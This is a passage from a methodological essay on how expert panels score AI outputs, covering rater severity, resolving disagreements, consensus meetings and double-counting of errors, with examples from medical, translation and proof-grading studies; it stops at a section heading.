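Suppose a yes-or-no criterion, for which τ can be 0, has a difficulty of 0.5, and a plan has a quality of 1.5. For a lenient rater with λ = −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which means an 82% chance of a yes. For a severe rater with λ = 0.5, it is 0.5, which means a 62% chance. If the plan's quality were 4.5, the chances would be 99% for the lenient rater and 97% for the severe one. Severity therefore matters most for outputs near the boundary, and a flat two-point correction does not account for this difference.

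A computer program estimates the values that best fit all the ratings at once. This requires overlap in the plans that raters score. If no shared plans link Dev and Eva, either directly or through other raters, the program can't separate a rater's harshness from the poor quality of the work they received.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a version of the model to ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on four seven-point scales. In the plain averages, T5 led the AI models, but after adjustment two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of it. The ranking therefore depended on how the analysts treated severity, but the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, especially as many summaries had only one rater and some estimates came from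 small samples.

The basic model also assumes that each rater, like Ana, is equally severe on every case and at every stage of the scoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions make this assumption and proposes an extension without it. More flexible models generally need more ratings because they have more values to estimate, and expert panels rarely have enough. Sunkavalli found a similar limit with AI judges. Correcting them against human scores removed their constant offset and, in the worst case, cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but each judge's particular disagreements remained.

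### Does training suppress expertise?

Calibration can look like a way to force raters to agree. A clinician who learns that she must match the lead expert's scores to pass the entry test may stop reporting a danger that only she has noticed.

The objection applies only to some disagreements. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues had experienced examiners mark exam scripts after a training round based on the principal examiner's marks. They then discussed answers that had still received different marks. Of 64 biology answers, 21 involved a clear misuse of the mark scheme, which training ought to prevent. But for most of the biology answers it was unclear what the student meant, and for most of the 56 English answers it was unclear what the mark scheme valued. More training on those would mainly teach examiners to copy the principal examiner. The researchers chose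 difficult answers, so little can be inferred from the proportions about ordinary marking.

A panel can answer much of the objection by using disagreements in the pilot to revise the guide before training raters with it. The clinician who wanted blood pressure readings every 15 minutes was able to argue for them, and the panel recorded her dissent when it chose a limit of 30 minutes. In training she learns to apply that limit, whether or not she agrees with it. If she later meets a plan with a danger that the guide doesn't cover, she should score it by the guide and report the danger, so that the panel can decide whether to change the rule for every system. McCaffrey and colleagues likewise treat poor agreement as a sign that the guide may need revision.

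This answer is weaker if one senior expert decides the practice scores alone, or if the panel dismisses people who disagree without asking why. Suppose 12 clinicians take an entry test and four fail. The remaining eight will probably agree more closely than the original 12, even if the four who failed had good reasons for their scores. The panel should read those reasons before it dismisses anyone, and report how many people it dismissed.

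## How borderline cases are settled

Trained raters with a clear guide still sometimes give the same output different scores. Before scoring begins, a panel should decide how it will turn conflicting ratings into one final score, because people who choose the method after seeing the ratings can pick one that gives the score they want.

Suppose three clinicians rate how safe a dosing plan is from 1 to 5. The plan has the right dose, lists the right signs to monitor and specifies when to stop the infusion. Two clinicians give it 4. The third gives it 1 because it restarts the infusion at the full rate as soon as the patient's blood pressure recovers, and she thinks the pressure could then fall again. The scoring guide has no rule about restarting.

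### From three ratings to one score

The *average* of 1, 4 and 4 is 3, which none of the clinicians chose. Averaging uses every rating, and over many plans it cancels out some of the raters' random errors. For a single plan it can mislead. A 3 suggests a mediocre plan, whereas these clinicians think it is either good or dangerous. Very different sets of ratings can have the same average:

| Ratings | Average | Median | Majority | Gap between highest and lowest |
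|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | none | 2 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | none | 4 |

The *median*, or middle rating, is 4. It would still be 4 if the third clinician had given a 2 or a 3, so one differing rater has little effect on it, whether that rater was careless or had carefully spotted a danger. With two raters the median is the same as the average, so it doesn't help the many studies that can't afford a third.

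A *majority vote* also gives 4. Voting works well for yes-or-no criteria, where an odd number of raters always produces a majority, but on a five-point scale there may be none. The final score also doesn't show whether the vote was three to nothing or two to one. And the majority can be wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos. The narrator of a video on meiosis said that DNA replicates in prophase I, when it actually replicates before the cell starts to divide. An AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who remarked that they didn't know enough to judge.

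When two raters disagree, many panels bring in a third, but they need a rule for using the new score. Suppose two clinicians score a plan 1 and 4, and a third gives it 2. The final score is 2 if the third rating replaces the others or if the panel takes the median, 2.33 if it averages all three, and 1.5 if it averages the two closest. The panel must also decide whether to show the third rater the earlier ratings and the reasons for them. Without them, the third rater gives an independent opinion but may overlook the line that caused the dispute. A rater who reads both sets of reasons can rule on that line, but may side with whoever writes more persuasively.

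In *discussion to consensus*, the raters explain their scores and agree on one. In the example, the other two clinicians would learn why their colleague objected to restarting the infusion. They might realize they had missed that line and lower their scores, or they might explain that the drug wears off within minutes, leading her to raise hers. Either way, the raters would have a reason for the final score. However, discussion takes time, and the agreed score no longer counts as three independent opinions.

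In *review by a second expert*, one person grades and another checks the grades, intervening only where she disagrees. This is cheaper, but a clinician who sees that the first grader gave the plan a 4 may not look hard for a reason to give it a 1.

The last route is *exclusion*, in which the panel drops the output as unresolvable. This is reasonable if the task is faulty, for example if it leaves out a fact about the drug that would settle the dispute. But the plans a panel can't agree on are seldom a random sample, and dropping them can change a ranking. Suppose two systems each write 100 plans. The panel passes 60 of system A's plans, fails 20 and can't decide on 20. It passes 70 of system B's, fails 25 and can't decide on 5. Without the undecided plans, the pass rate is 75% for A and 74% for B. If they count as failures, B leads 70% to 60%. A panel that excludes outputs should therefore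 report how many it excluded for each system.

### Which disagreements to take further

Most panels use more than one of these routes. They average small differences and send large ones to a discussion or another rater. The rule that separates small differences from large ones is called a *trigger*.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*. Three raters scored 150 AI answers to patients' questions about vision loss caused by brain disease, giving each answer five scores from 1 to 5 without consulting one another. If their ratings for any of the five differed by two points or more, they discussed the answer with a reference answer in front of them, and a fourth expert decided if they still couldn't agree. If the gap was smaller, the study used the average. Ratings of 1, 4 and 4 would therefore lead to a discussion,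 while 3, 4 and 4 would be averaged to 3.67.

Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three AI models on 100 textbook cases, with two raters scoring each answer from 1 to 6 in four areas. The raters discussed an answer if their scores differed by two points in any area, or if they disagreed at all about whether the diagnosis was right or the advice was unsafe. If they still couldn't agree, a third expert decided. The stricter rule for safety makes sense because unsafe answers were rare: two from ChatGPT-5.2, four from Gemini 3 Pro and five from DeepSeek-V3.2. One more unsafe verdict would have raised ChatGPT's rate by half, from 2% to 3%.

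The same two-point trigger is much less sensitive on a short scale. *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, the test of AI advice, measures *goal displacement*, in which reassurance replaces the practical help a user asked for. Raters score each answer from 0 to 3, so a two-point gap covers two thirds of the scale. When two raters' scores differ by that much, they read each other's reasons, agree on a joint score and explain it in writing.

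In the same test, a rater who can't decide between two neighbouring scores gives the lower one. If the scores are further apart, such as 0 and 2, she flags the answer instead of guessing. The first rule is meant to be cautious, but a lower score counts against the AI system only on some scales, such as advancing the user's goal. On the displacement scale, it counts in the system's favour.

The headline results count an answer as displaced if its two ratings average at least 2. An answer rated 1 and 3 is therefore a failure, but one rated 1 and 2 is not. Using only the lower or only the higher rating didn't change the ranking of the models, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on how the panel treated disagreements.

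A panel can also refer a fixed share of outputs to another rater. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 patient cases in English and Polish, which produced 360 responses. Two physicians scored each response out of 24 and differed on 125, mostly by one or two points. A third physician scored the 18 responses with the largest gaps (5% of the total), which ranged from three to eight points, and this score replaced the average of the first two. The other 107 disputed responses kept the average.

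This keeps the workload predictable, but the limit depends on how much the physicians disagree across the whole batch. If they had disagreed by twice as much on every response, the third physician would still have seen only 18. A trigger based on total scores can also miss disagreements that cancel out. If one physician gave a response two points for the diagnosis and none for the proposed tests, and the other did the reverse, their totals would match even though they disagreed about both.

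In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011) proposed using the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters usually agree, to identify discordant ratings. This is useful because a two-point gap is worth investigating only when the raters rarely differ by that much.

None of these triggers can catch a mistake that every rater makes, such as accepting the error about DNA in the study by Dong and colleagues. A panel can look for such mistakes by also discussing a random sample of undisputed outputs.

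### Does discussion improve scores?

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, wrote that discussion to full consensus was usually accepted as the best way to set reference grades for diabetic eye disease, but that few people had compared it with other ways of resolving disagreements. They compared these methods and examined how the choice affected AI models that detect the disease.

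Discussion should help with this task because graders have to find tiny features such as microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. If one grader points to a bulge that two others overlooked, they can look again and see it. The clinicians who disagree about restarting an infusion may have nothing comparable to look at. Any study that uses the consensus grade as its reference is also circular, because a majority vote that differs from the consensus counts as wrong by definition. Such a study can show how often the two methods differ but not which one is closer to the truth.

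Raters who have just talked to each other will usually agree more, whether or not their scores have improved. A more informative check is whether they also agree more with raters who did not take part in the discussion.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, did this with grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels, one of which met by video. The panels drew on the same 25 cancer research applications and followed NIH procedure closely. Three reviewers first scored each application independently, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half and gave final scores. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey afterwards, 78% called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

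The researchers had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together. It did the opposite. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the figures as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

- 0.084 between individual reviewers before discussion
- 0.665 between reviewers on the same panel after discussion
- −0.052 between panels after discussion

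Reviewers at any one meeting came to agree fairly well, but an applicant's final score depended heavily on which panel had discussed the application.

Pier and colleagues recorded the meetings to find out why. They looked for *score calibration talk*, their term for reviewers discussing what a score means, such as when one tells a colleague that her comments are harsher than her score. NIH leaves terms such as "outstanding" and "exceptional" open so that reviewers can use their own judgment, and each panel seems to have settled on its own meaning for them. Carnes and Pier counted 71 instances of such talk. Reviewers' scores converged more when they spent more time on it (r = 0.936), and the applications on which scores converged most within panels tended to be those on which scores moved apart between panels.

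Four panels are too few to prove that the discussion caused the drift. The choice of applications probably also lowered the agreement figures. All 25 projects eventually won funding, some after a second attempt, so the reviewers were mostly judging small differences between good applications.

Other studies of grant panels also give little reason to think that discussion improves accuracy much. Pier and colleagues cite an experiment at the Academy of Finland that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels. Both panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large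 European research programme, found very high agreement among the independent assessments, and between them and the scores agreed in meetings.

The best comparison from AI evaluation is more encouraging. In *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, He, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had two panels of eight physicians score the same 320 answers about health at high altitude. One panel was from a hospital in Beijing and the other from a hospital in Tibet. Each panel discussed every answer and agreed on whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for comprehensiveness, accuracy, relevance and clarity. The researchers then compared the averages of these four scores.

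| Model | Average, panel 1 | Average, panel 2 | Agreement between panels (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.88 | 6.94 | 0.822 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.33 | 7.37 | 0.658 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.53 | 7.63 | 0.712 |
| Tencent HY 2.0 | 6.06 | 6.36 | 0.805 |

The correlations show how reliable one panel's score would be on its own. They are far higher than any Pier and colleagues found between panels, and both panels ranked the four models in the same order. The physicians had some advantages over the grant reviewers. They had all trained on one scoring guide, and every question came with a reference answer. Grant applications have none, and reviewers must guess how the proposed research will turn out.

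That difference probably explains much of the contrast, though He and colleagues did not test it. They also report no individual ratings from before the discussions, so their results can't show whether 16 physicians scoring alone would have done as well with less effort.

Elizabeth Pier asked, in UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, whether reviewers would do better not to meet. For panels that score AI outputs, the answer probably depends on what the raters disagree about. A meeting is worthwhile if they can check something outside their own opinions, such as a line in the plan, a reference answer or a drug's prescribing information. If they can only negotiate what a score of 3 means, shared anchor examples are a better remedy, because another panel will settle on a different meaning.

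### A second look without a meeting

Raters can also reconsider an output without talking to anyone. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this on machine translation in *MQM Re-Annotation*. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error in a translation, name its type and call it major or minor, and the score is calculated from these marks. In re-annotation, a translator receives a translation that is already marked and can delete, change or add marks.

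The researchers used news articles translated by 16 systems from Chinese into English and by 13 systems from English into German, counting a human translation as one system in each set. Eight translators worked on the Chinese-English translations and ten on the English-German ones. Three translators first marked each document separately. One of the three, chosen at random, then reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. In a separate part of the study, two of the three also reviewed marks made by an automatic system. None of the reviewers knew where the marks had come from.

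When translators reviewed the error marks from a first pass, they deleted 10% to 11% of their own and 21% to 25% of a colleague's. They also added marks for errors the first pass had missed. These additions equaled 30% of the original number of marks for Chinese and 41% for German when translators reviewed their own work, and 59% and 55% when they reviewed a colleague's.

To see whether this had improved the marks, Riley and colleagues compared the translator who had reviewed her own work with each of the two who had swapped. Neither side had seen the other side's marks, so they couldn't have influenced each other as members of a grant panel do. Agreement rose on both of the measures used, which have a maximum of 1:

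| | Before the second look | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: which words contain errors | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Chinese to English: which translation is better | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English to German: which words contain errors | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| English to German: which translation is better | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

The translators marked more text the second time, which could by itself explain some of the extra overlap. But they also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, so the second look probably made the marks more accurate. The improvement was modest, and the translators still disagreed about much of what counted as an error.

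Reviewers may also accept marks that they should delete. To measure this, the researchers added false marks to one document in each language pair, labeling one or two words as a major error where none of the three translators had found anything wrong. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese document and 25% in the German one. A few reviewers accounted for much of this. The median reviewer kept 9% in Chinese and 13.5% in German, while one reviewer kept 79%. A panel that relies on a second reviewer could plant some false marks to test whether she is checking.

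Experts can respond to an AI judge in the same way. In Dong and colleagues' study, the 12 raters first scored 12 videos alone on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI judge's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The raters were warned that the AI could be wrong, but were not told that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with false ones at least two points away.

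Where the AI's scores were genuine, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, and the alpha between them rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The AI may have helped less than this suggests, because one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group of experts rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice could explain part of the gain. The higher alpha shows that the experts agreed more, but the ratings of 12 people who have read the same score would move closer together even if that score were wrong.

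The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted false scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, but only 55% of those that were four points off. The planted errors may have been easier to catch than usual, because the researchers kept only those that a viewer could verify from the video and on which experts clearly agreed.

Experts who failed to object to a false AI score usually did not adopt it. The experts revised 21% of their ratings next to planted errors and 17% next to correct AI scores. Committing to their own scores first may have protected them. Raters who see the AI's verdict before they form an opinion lack that protection. In the study of agent records by Mohl and colleagues, the test set's graders had access to the AI tools' findings, which may have inflated the apparent agreement between the tools and the graders.

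### Seniority, conformity and lost dissent

Critics of consensus worry that the most senior panel member decides the score. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding round in which patients and other non-scientists reviewed proposals alongside scientists. Agreement appeared to improve after discussion for every type of reviewer, but participants also said they perceived a hierarchy. If the clinician who gave the dosing plan a 1 is the youngest on the panel and a head of department gave it a 4, she may withdraw her objection without changing her mind.

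People also conform to the group when nobody outranks them, and some procedures encourage it. At the NIH, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud. The other panel members then vote privately, but the NIH expects them to stay within the range of those scores and to tell the panel if they don't. *NIH peer review* found that only 43% of assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also recorded changes in their scores for the separate criteria. Nobody knows why, but some may not have bothered to update those scores, and others may have moved towards the group without finding a strength or weakness they had misjudged.

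Finally, a consensus score leaves no record of dissent. A reader who sees only "4" can't know that one clinician considered the plan dangerous, and if patients later come to harm after infusions are restarted, nobody can look up who warned of it.

Panels can reduce these problems without giving up discussion. If raters submit independent scores with written reasons before anyone speaks, the head of department has to respond to a junior colleague's reason, such as "restarts at the full rate without a new blood pressure reading", and not just to the low score. The chair can ask the person with the outlying score to speak first. Any rater who then changes a score should note which fact or argument persuaded them.

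The panel should keep the original ratings next to the final score. Li and colleagues did this and calculated agreement from the original ratings. Readers can't tell from the joint scores of the two high-altitude panels whether eight physicians had agreed from the start or one had persuaded the other seven.

Each ruling should also go into the guide as a precedent, with the reason for it, because later cases won't be identical. Suppose the clinicians cap a plan's score at 2 if it restarts the infusion at the full rate without a new reading, because they are worried about a second fall in pressure. If another plan restarts at half the rate, raters who know that reason can work out whether the ruling applies, or send the case back.

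### Reporting a split

Raters sometimes still disagree after they have read the same lines, checked the same facts and understood each other's reasons. The panel can then force a single answer or report the split. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of grant reviewers, argues that some disagreement is desirable, because no reviewer knows a whole field and different experts notice different things. If a panel includes a pharmacist and a nurse because they know different things, treating every difference between them as an error makes little sense.

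A split can be more useful than any single number. For the dosing plan, the panel could report "4, 4 and 1; one clinician objects to restarting at the full rate." A hospital could then ask its own specialists about that instruction, and a developer would know what to investigate. Neither would learn of the objection if the panel reported only a score of 3.

The same holds for comparisons between systems. If every plan from system A receives 3, 3 and 3 and every plan from system B receives 1, 4 and 4, both systems average 3, but one clinician considers all 100 of B's plans unsafe. The panel can report the share of outputs with such a split next to the average, or rank the systems twice, once by the lowest rating for each output and once by the highest. If the order changes, readers need to know that the ranking depends on whose judgment they accept.

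There are good reasons to settle some disagreements. Many come from a slip, an overlooked sentence or an unclear rule, and reporting those as differences of professional opinion would overstate their importance. Some users also need a decision. A hospital has to either allow the plan or reject it, and it might reasonably reject any plan that even one clinician considers dangerous. But that means deciding how much risk to accept, which the hospital can do more sensibly if it can still see that clinician's score of 1.

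## When several faults count as one error

Two raters can agree on everything that is wrong with a dosing plan and still score it differently. If a wrong weight makes the dose and the volume wrong too, one rater may take off three points and another only one. Raters have to agree on which faults belong to the same error before the panel can deduct points for it only once.

Faults can belong together in different ways:

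- Two criteria ask about the same thing, so one fault fails both. If a guide has the criteria "says when to stop the infusion" and "gives complete monitoring instructions", a plan with no stopping rule fails both.
- The system makes the same slip several times, such as writing "mg" for "mL" on every line of a table.
- An upstream error, such as the wrong weight, makes later parts wrong.

Experts can remove overlapping criteria from the guide before anyone scores, but raters have to find repeated slips and chains of errors as they read the output.

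### Criteria that overlap

For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote scoring guides for 103 questions about dialect and culture. Their instructions required that no two criteria penalise the same error and that each fact appear in exactly one criterion.

The rule takes care to apply because these guides have two kinds of criteria. The experts listed what a correct answer must contain before they saw the answers they would score. After reading each answer, they added criteria that deduct points for its errors. Suppose a question asks what a proverb means, and the right meaning is worth 4 points. An answer that leaves out the meaning ends up 4 points behind a correct one. An answer that gives the wrong meaning also misses those 4 points, and if the expert adds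 "gives a false meaning, −4", it ends up 8 points behind because of a single misunderstanding. A panel may want this difference, since a false explanation can do more harm than a missing one, but it should choose the extra penalty deliberately.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the same prohibition into a prompt for writing rubrics with a language model. They also instruct the model to split compound criteria. Their example has one criterion for identifying George Washington as the first US president and another for mentioning that he served two terms. Although these criteria test different facts, an answer that names John Adams, who served one term, fails both because of one mistake. Splitting can therefore leave several criteria dependent on the same fact. When they had a model refine its health rubrics, 4.4% of the changes removed redundancy, so the prompt had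 probably not prevented all of it.

Writers can check a pair of criteria by trying to describe an output that meets only the first and one that meets only the second. If they can't describe either, they have written the same criterion twice. If they can describe only one, the broader criterion contains the narrower one. For example, a plan can say when to stop the infusion and still have incomplete monitoring instructions, but its instructions can't be complete without a stopping rule. The writers could fix this by limiting the broader criterion to which signs to check and how often. The check would not catch the Washington problem, because neither of those criteria contains the other, and only a rater who reads the answer can see that it failed both because of one mistake.

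### Lost credit and deductions for the same flaw

Overlap is easy to miss when a guide awards points in one place and deducts them in another. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) report an example from ProofGrader, their AI system for marking proofs. They compared its marks with experts' marks on 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems, each marked from 0 to 7. The marking schemes give points for reaching certain checkpoints and list deductions for typical mistakes.

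ProofGrader's marks were more than one point too low for 12.2% of proofs and more than one point too high for 10.8%. The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs differed from the expert mark by at least two points. They found that one conceptual error could stop a proof from earning several checkpoints and also trigger a general deduction for a major error, so a proof with substantial progress could score 0 out of 7. In their example, DeepSeek R1 analysed several cases of a problem correctly but finished with a wrong expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

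Ma and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 proofs had this problem, and they chose proofs with badly wrong marks, so the finding can't show how common it is. It also doesn't show that human experts deduct marks twice for one error, since the experts' marks were the standard of comparison.

The marking schemes already had a partial safeguard. The prompt for writing them says to apply only the largest deduction, which prevents two deductions from adding up, but one flaw can still lead to both lost checkpoints and a deduction.

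A cap on the total can avoid this. One scheme awards 1 point for setting up the problem, 2 for each of two intermediate steps and 2 for proving a lemma, a smaller result that the proof needs. If the lemma is flawed, the total can't exceed 5. A proof that is correct except for a lemma that earns no points gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5, so the cap doesn't change its score. A 2-point deduction instead of the cap would reduce that to 3. The cap lowers the score only if a rater gives the flawed lemma partial credit. With 1 point for the lemma, the total would drop from 6 to 5.

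### Why correlated scores don't prove double charging

A panel might look for overlap by checking whether scores on different criteria rise and fall together. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three AI research agents on 70 consulting tasks. One consultant scored each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- data integrity (accurate facts and sources)
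- analytical rigor (sound reasoning)
- relevance and focus
- execution precision (correct calculations and other operations)
- format and deliverability (a usable document)

A senior expert had reviewed the criteria beforehand, partly to make sure they were mutually exclusive, but scores on different criteria still tended to rise and fall together. The correlations between pairs of criteria averaged about 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The lowest was 0.45, between data integrity and format, and the highest was 0.74, between data integrity and execution.

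Some of this may come from counting the same error twice. An agent that invents a sales figure loses points for data integrity, and may lose more for execution because its later calculations use that figure. Asthana and colleagues write that execution collapses when an agent fabricates its input data.

But the scores could be correlated even if each mistake lowered only one of them. Weak responses often contain several unrelated mistakes, such as a misread table and a missing section. The same consultant gave all five scores, so a halo effect is possible. Quality control may also have brought the scores closer together. Reviewers checked whether the execution score matched the share of numerical checks the response passed, and whether the data integrity score matched its results on checks of sources and built-in traps. They treated mismatches as suspicious.

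OpenAI's o3 agent received 35 zeros, seven on each of the five criteria, but only seven of its responses had any zeros, so each of those seven scored 0 on every criterion. If an agent crashes before it writes its report, all five zeros come from one failure. An AI classifier that read the consultants' comments tagged seven o3 responses with a technical failure, though the paper does not report whether they were the same seven. Gemini's 74 zeros were spread over 21 responses, about 3.5 each, and Claude's 62 over 29, about 2.1 each.

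The criteria can also fail separately. Twelve other responses passed at least 80% of the task-specific checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was execution in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Data integrity and execution therefore do not measure exactly the same thing, despite their high correlation.

### Planting one fault to test the guide

A panel can test whether it penalizes one fault more than once by putting a single fault into a correct output and seeing how far the score falls. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to design scores for software that turns document pages into text and tables. One scenario changes an amount on a form from $4,200 to $4,700. Under the paper's policy, a critical error like this must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, while a harmless change of format must not lower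 it.

They set a target for the total drop because one change can count as several errors and also lower a separate score for how much of the page the software recovered. If the software swaps two column headers, for example, every number in both columns has the wrong label, and a program that checks each number separately could report dozens of errors from that one swap.

The final score for most kinds of content is the lower of two numbers:

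> S = min(m, c)

Here m is the score for recovering the content, and c is 1 minus the combined penalties for the errors found, with a minimum of 0. Suppose the swapped headers reduce m from 1 to 0.94 and carry penalties of 0.12, so that c is 0.88. The final score is the lower of the two, 0.88, a drop of 12 points out of 100. If the benchmark subtracted both losses, the score would be 0.82, a drop of 18 points. Using the lower score avoids counting the same fault in both m and c, but c can still include several penalties for one change.

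The tests detect penalties that are too small better than penalties that are too large. Critical errors must lower the score by at least 10 points and major errors by at least 5, but neither has an upper limit. A 40-point deduction for one critical error would pass even if the software had counted that error four times. Only minor errors, which may lower the score by 1 to 25 points, and harmless changes have a maximum. The formatting score met its target in 96% of scenarios with critical errors, compared with 5% for the previous version of the benchmark. This shows that the new score follows the policy, although the researchers wrote the policy themselves and tuned the score on these scenarios.

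To detect when one error is penalized twice, a panel also needs an upper limit on how many points that error should lose. The clinicians could take a perfect dosing plan, remove only the stopping rule, and have raters score it without telling them what changed. If the omission should lower the score by half a point but lowers it by a point and a half, raters are also deducting points for it under another criterion.

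### When the same slip recurs

MQM, the translation error-marking method that Riley and colleagues used, has formal rules for repeated mistakes. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary, defines *recurring errors* as two or more errors with the same wrong text and the same error type. It also defines *recurring error conflation*, an option that reduces the count of such errors in the summary, but only for certain error types. Every instance stays in the full error list, so anyone who disagrees with the reduction can recalculate the score.

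The definition does not specify the size of the reduction, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose a 1,000-word leaflet mistranslates "twice a day" as "every two days" 12 times, and the panel has set a 5-point penalty for this error. In its simplest form, the MQM score is 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words).

| Rule | Penalty points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every instance in full | 12 × 5 = 60 | 94.0 |
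| Count the first in full and the other 11 at one fifth | 5 + 11 × 1 = 16 | 98.4 |
| Count the error once | 5 | 99.5 |

More generally, if raters deduct p points for the first instance and a fraction q of that for each repeat, they deduct p × (1 + q × (n − 1)) points for n instances. A small q makes sense if an editor can correct all the instances with one search, and a larger q if each instance could mislead a different reader, for example when patients read only the page about their own drug.

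Panels should usually combine repeated errors only within one output. Asthana and colleagues found the same faulty line of code, which used the wrong command to fill in a table in a Word document, in several of Gemini's responses. Although a developer can treat this as one gap in the model's knowledge, a client who needs several reports still has to deal with several failures. Counting the error once for the whole test would understate how often the system fails.

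An error that recurs may have a different cause each time. A plan might contain "5 mg" instead of "50 mg" twice, once because the system misread the chart and once because it made a typing error in the summary. Different errors can also share a cause. An outdated glossary, for example, may lead a translator to use the wrong terms for both "syringe pump" and "flow rate".

MQM therefore records an *error root cause* separately. MQM's glossary defines it as the cause at the far end of the chain that leads to an error, and raters choose it from a standard list of objects and actions. This cause can lie outside the translation, as the old glossary does. A panel that scores AI outputs rarely knows what happened in a model's training, so it usually looks for the earliest mistake in the output or in the record of the agent's work.

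### Tracing a failure back to its source

Mistakes that cause further mistakes appear to be common in long tasks. The AI classifier in the consulting study found comments about cascading mathematical errors for 96 of the 210 responses. This is a rough estimate, because a second classifier based on keywords often assigned different tags. The average overlap was 0.34, where 1 would mean identical tags.

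One task is a good example of a chain. The agent has to advise a clothing company whether to sign a fixed shipping contract or pay market rates plus a fuel surcharge. A policy file contains an old fuel price of $400 per ton, but its rules require the agent to look up the current price, which the task's author assumed was about $620. Asthana and colleagues report that several agents used the $400 price without checking.

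| Step | With the old price | With the current price |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price per ton | $400 | $620 |
| Surcharge for 8,100 tons | $3.240 million | $5.022 million |
| Market rate of $4.950 million plus surcharge | $8.190 million | $9.972 million |
| Fixed contract | $9.900 million | $9.900 million |
| Recommendation | pay market rates | sign the contract |

A rater can trace the failure back from the recommendation. The agent chose the lower of its two totals, so the comparison is sound. It added the surcharge correctly and multiplied the price by the right number of tons. But it used the wrong price. The file included an instruction to look up the current price, so no earlier mistake explains this one, and the price is the root-cause error.

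The rater is looking for the root cause, which is the earliest mistake that affected the result. This isn't always the first mistake in the output. If the agent had misspelled Rotterdam in its first line, the misspelling would come before the price but would have no effect on the recommendation.

A rater can use a *counterfactual test* to check whether an earlier mistake caused a later fault. She corrects the wrong value, keeps everything else the system did, and works out the later part again. If the result is now right, the earlier mistake caused the fault. If it is still wrong, the later part contains a mistake of its own, or another earlier mistake affects it.

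The test distinguishes between the two fictional dosing plans that each scored 1 out of 5 against the answer key. Both gave the weight as 88 kg instead of 80 kg.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the plan | 110 ÷ 2 = 55 mL/h | 110 ÷ 4 = 27.5 mL/h |
| Rate after correcting only the weight | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 mL/h | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 mL/h |
| Correct rate | 50 mL/h | 50 mL/h |

Output A has one root-cause error. Output B has two, because its rate stays wrong after the rater corrects the weight. How many points each output should then lose for its later parts is a separate decision.

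The same reasoning applies to proofs. In one proof that ProofGrader marked too low, o3 had mislabelled a point. The approach was valid, but ProofGrader treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unjustified. If a reader corrects the label and the later steps hold, the proof has one small error. Ma and colleagues found that marks for geometry proofs were especially unstable because each step depends on so many others. ProofGrader sometimes ignored an important error and sometimes rejected everything after a trivial one.

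### When a later part only looks inherited

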